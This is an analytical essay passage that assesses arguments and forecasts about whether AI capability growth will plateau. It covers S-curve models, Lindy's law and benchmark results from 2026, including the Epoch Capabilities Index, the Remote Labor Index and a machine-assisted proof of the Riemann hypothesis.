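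Modis tries to get round this by locating the "knee", the stage at which growth begins to look explosive. He calculates that the knee comes no later than about 13% of the way to the ceiling, and concludes in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that only about another tenfold growth can follow. The calculation holds if we know where the knee is, but an exponential has the same shape at every stage, and where it seems to turn upwards depends on the scale of the axes. Observers in 1975 and 2005 could each have looked at a graph of chip density and placed the knee in their own decade.

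Fisher and Severini add that S-curves suit quantities with a natural maximum, such as the share of people who use the internet, much better than they suit technology as a whole. Even for internet use, Modis went wrong. In 2005 he fitted a curve that levelled off at about 72%, and about 92% of Americans are now online. (He had described the forecast as notional.)

### Runs of S-curves

The futurist Ray Kurzweil, Modis's long-standing opponent, accepts that each technology follows an S-curve. He replies that a new technology takes over when an old one flattens, and that this "cascade of S-curves" keeps overall progress exponential. Ord, in the discussion thread with Tremlett, allows that AI may work this way too.

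How well this sustains a trend depends on the supply of new technologies. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, prove a theorem for the case where several technologies' contributions multiply. If three technologies each double performance every year while they are young, together they improve it eightfold a year. The pace drops to fourfold when the first matures and to twofold when the second does, and progress stops when the third matures. So a fixed set of S-curves produces growth that looks exponential for a long time but is gradually slowing. To keep the pace constant, new technologies have to arrive as fast as old ones mature.

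Sometimes a trend stops because no new technology arrives to extend it. Astral Codex Ten attributes the rise in the airspeed record to three or four generations of engines, from propellers to ramjets. The record has stood at about 3,500 km/h since ramjets reached their limit, because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

The AI researcher François Chollet gave a more general reason for doubt in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). He simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers who could each put in the same total effort took turns choosing the best discovery left. On average, the first researcher's discoveries were worth 801 points, the second's 310 and the third's 246. Chollet argued that new paradigms also come from a limited pool, so they get harder to find too, and exponentially growing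 resources produce only linear progress. The result depends on the pool being limited, an assumption he said he had no data to test.

AI has made at least one successful change of method since then. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best score among models that don't reason at length before answering rose by 6 points a year. After OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score overall rose by 14 points a year. The new method arrived in time and more than doubled the pace, but one success is only weak evidence that the next method will also arrive in time.

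### Would a plateau below the human level be a coincidence?

Dung defends extending the trend by arguing that a plateau just short of the human level would be quite a coincidence. If the gap remaining after GPT-4 was as small as Dung thought, a plateau would have to fall within that gap to prevent general AI.

We can roughly estimate how surprising that would be with a rule that Astral Codex Ten recommends for processes nobody understands, called Lindy's law. If all we know about a trend is that it has lasted for a time T, the chance that it lasts at least another t is

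T ÷ (T + t)

Astral Codex Ten counts about seven years of scaling, which gives a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years, a 41% chance that it lasts ten more years and a 9% chance that it lasts until 2100. The same formula gives Dung only moderate support when applied to ability instead of time. The chance that the ceiling lies in the remaining gap is 25% if the progress up to GPT-4 was three times as large as that gap, and 9% if it was ten times as large, so a ceiling there would not be much of a coincidence in either case.

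Lindy's law also assumes complete ignorance, but we know, for example, that developers can't keep multiplying their spending. Astral Codex Ten offers the rule only as a default, and challenges critics to accept it or produce their own model. That seems a fair challenge to someone who merely says that all exponentials end, but the arguments about cost and data are attempts at such a model.

A more basic weakness in Dung's argument is that it treats the human level as an arbitrary point on the scale, which it may not be for a model that learns from human text. A model that predicted such text perfectly would reproduce people's mistakes along with their knowledge, so its gains might well fade near the level of the people who wrote it.

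Dung considers this possibility in a note and replies that models process information faster than people and can hold more in memory, so they could reason better than people from the same text. Models also increasingly learn from images and other data. A model learns from millions of writers, and one that matched the best of them in every subject would already be ahead of any one person.

Reinforcement learning weakens the objection further, at least where a computer can check the answers. Chess and Go programs passed the human level without levelling off there. Mathematics now seems to be going the same way, since an AI has proved a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 160 years. Where people have to judge the answers, the human level could still matter, because their judgement limits the quality of the training. Even then, an AI might somewhat surpass its judges,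 since recognising good work is often easier than producing it.

Finally, the coincidence argument works only against predictions of a sudden stop, and progress could slow gradually instead. If each doubling of effective compute takes 20% longer than the last, general AI could arrive a century late even if there is no ceiling near the human level.

### What the plateau forecasts predicted

In March 2022 Gary Marcus wrote in a Nautilus essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns" from scale, and recommended combining neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols. GPT-4 came out a year later and was much better than its predecessors. Marcus can fairly point out that today's systems are partly hybrids, because they write and run code and use proof checkers. But their core models are still large neural networks,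 and these have improved greatly since the essay.

The next wave of forecasts came in late 2024. In November The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model was a smaller improvement than earlier ones. Sutskever told Reuters that the 2010s had been the "age of scaling" and that the field was now back in an age of discovery. At a conference in December he said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", because the supply of data was not growing with compute. In the same talk he discussed AI agents, synthetic data and longer reasoning as possible successors to pre-training, and he expected superintelligence eventually.

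Sutskever was partly right. OpenAI released the disappointing model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it is the last model in Epoch AI's list to set a record among models without long reasoning. Reasoning models were already ahead of it when it came out. Published training sets have also stopped growing. But the index doesn't show that pre-training had stalled. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, almost 9 points above GPT-4o, which came out nine months earlier. GPT-4o, released fourteen months after the original GPT-4, had scored less than 3 points above it. Judged by these scores, the slow period for models without long reasoning was 2023 and early 2024, before most of the reports appeared.

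In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. It found that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield general AI. This isn't a forecast of a plateau, though people often cite it as one, because a respondent could expect rapid progress for years and still think the last steps would take a new idea. The answer also has no date, so only general AI built by current methods could prove it wrong.

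OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 raised more doubts. Marcus called the model "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", and Cal Newport asked in The New Yorker, "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" The disappointment had some basis, since GPT-5 scored 2.9 points more than o3, released less than four months earlier, while the trend implied a gain of about 4.3. Progress was only slightly slower than the trend, but people had been comparing GPT-5 with the jump to GPT-4, and OpenAI had released several models between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

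In February 2026, Ge and colleagues made the most precise forecast. They fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models and found a midpoint of 6 June 2025. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at the midpoint, so on this fit time horizons would never get much beyond twice their mid-2025 level. Their curve matched the data better than METR's exponential, but the comparison favoured it because they had chosen the curve that minimised errors in minutes. A ten-minute miss counted the same for a two-minute horizon as for a two-hour one, so the last few models largely determined the shape. METR had fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, where equal proportional errors count equally.

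Astral Codex Ten lists this forecast first among mistaken plateaus because the next model released contradicted it. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's chart still showed exponential growth in May 2026, when METR added its last point, for Claude Mythos. Ge and colleagues had said that the data could not rule out either curve and that they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are, and the failure of their own forecast supports that point.

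They also fitted a version with two S-curves, one for the underlying models and one for reasoning. In this version, the underlying models passed their midpoint in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its midpoint in June 2026. METR's chart ends just before June 2026, so testing this prediction requires other measures.

Ord's forecast dates from the same month. Asked where AI was on its current S-curve, he said he expected "a bit of slowdown this year, though not necessarily much", and that his predictions were more about "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He did not expect more of a slowdown in 2026 because reinforcement learning still had room to expand, a lot of new compute was about to arrive, and scores on tests that ignore cost might keep rising as developers spent more on each answer.

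### What happened in 2026

AI did not slow down in 2026. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, above the earlier trend. For three of the forecasts, the table compares the best score when the forecast was made with the best score later.

| Forecast | Best score then | Best score later | Gain per year |
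|---|---|---|---|
| End of pre-training, December 2024 | 142.7 | 155.1 (December 2025) | 12 points |
| Reactions to GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | 162.5 (early August 2026) | 12 points |
| Ord, February 2026 | 156.2 | 174 (November 2026) | 24 points |

The record rose 24 points in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and another 24 in the next 15 months. The exact figures are a little uncertain. Epoch AI's score for GPT-6 Astra was 166 when Lee analysed it in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and 169 by November, presumably because new test results had come in. But even if the record were three points lower, the gain since February would be about 20 points a year, well above the previous rate of 14.

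The Remote Labor Index rose even more steeply. It measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, video, graphic design and data analysis, is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to Import AI (2026), while GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. In November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for its closest rivals. Scores can't exceed 100%, so they will have to flatten at some point even if AI keeps improving just as fast. A slower rise in 2027 would therefore be poor evidence of a plateau.

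The third result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach, but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

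Together these results refute the claim that AI had reached a plateau in 2022, late 2024 or mid-2025. They also show that Ord was wrong to expect even a slight slowdown in 2026, unless the last weeks of the year greatly change the results. They don't test his main forecast, which is about 2027 and later. They also don't refute Sutskever or the AAAI's respondents, who doubted particular methods.

The failed forecasts are also weaker evidence against a future plateau than they may seem, because a real plateau would probably also follow a series of premature predictions. And some of the acceleration may come from AI helping with research, as METR believes is happening at Anthropic. If so, the old trend was never the right guide to whether progress would speed up or slow down.

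### Gains bought with more spending

The 2026 results don't show how much of the progress came from extra compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons, with a range of 31% to 71%, and that more compute accounts for the rest. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, time horizons would double about every nine months (six to fourteen across the range) instead of every four. The records set in 2026 are not evidence against such a slowdown, because compute kept growing throughout the year.

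The cost of using the best models matters too. Fable 5.2 set its Remote Labor Index record at a high effort setting, and Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that the model is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. This fits Ord's warning that scores on tests that ignore cost can keep rising while the practical benefits lag.

However, the same level of ability is quickly getting cheaper. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost per task. Some new models are also both better and faster. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a computer-use test, taking about 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. So developers in 2026 had ways to improve their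 models other than spending more on each answer. These figures don't cover training costs, and the companies publish too little to show how those have changed.

### Work that no program can check

Ord also warned that test scores have become less representative of a model's other abilities, because developers concentrate on skills they can reward automatically. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the extreme case, since a computer could check every line. Progress is uneven even among technical skills. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch AI's index but scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind an Anthropic model.

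The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence against Ord here, because people rather than programs judge whether an architectural drawing or a video is good enough. A sixteenfold rise in thirteen months would be hard to explain if the gains were confined to work that a computer can score. But a freelance project has a clear brief and ends with one finished product, while many jobs also require people to work out what needs doing, remember what happened last month and notice when the instructions are wrong.

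Epoch AI tested something closer to an ordinary job by giving models tasks from its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that researchers tried six models on 11 tasks in October, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and concluded that AI could "not yet" automate the work. In November, Epoch AI tested Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its index, along with four others. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

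Tests like this are small, and the freelance score was 2.5% only a year earlier, so it would be a mistake to treat their results as a limit on what AI can do. But they show that a model can set records on an index of many tests and still fall short at the everyday work of a small research organisation. Predicting general AI from the index requires assuming that this gap will close as the score rises, and there are too few repeated measurements of ordinary work to tell how fast it is closing.
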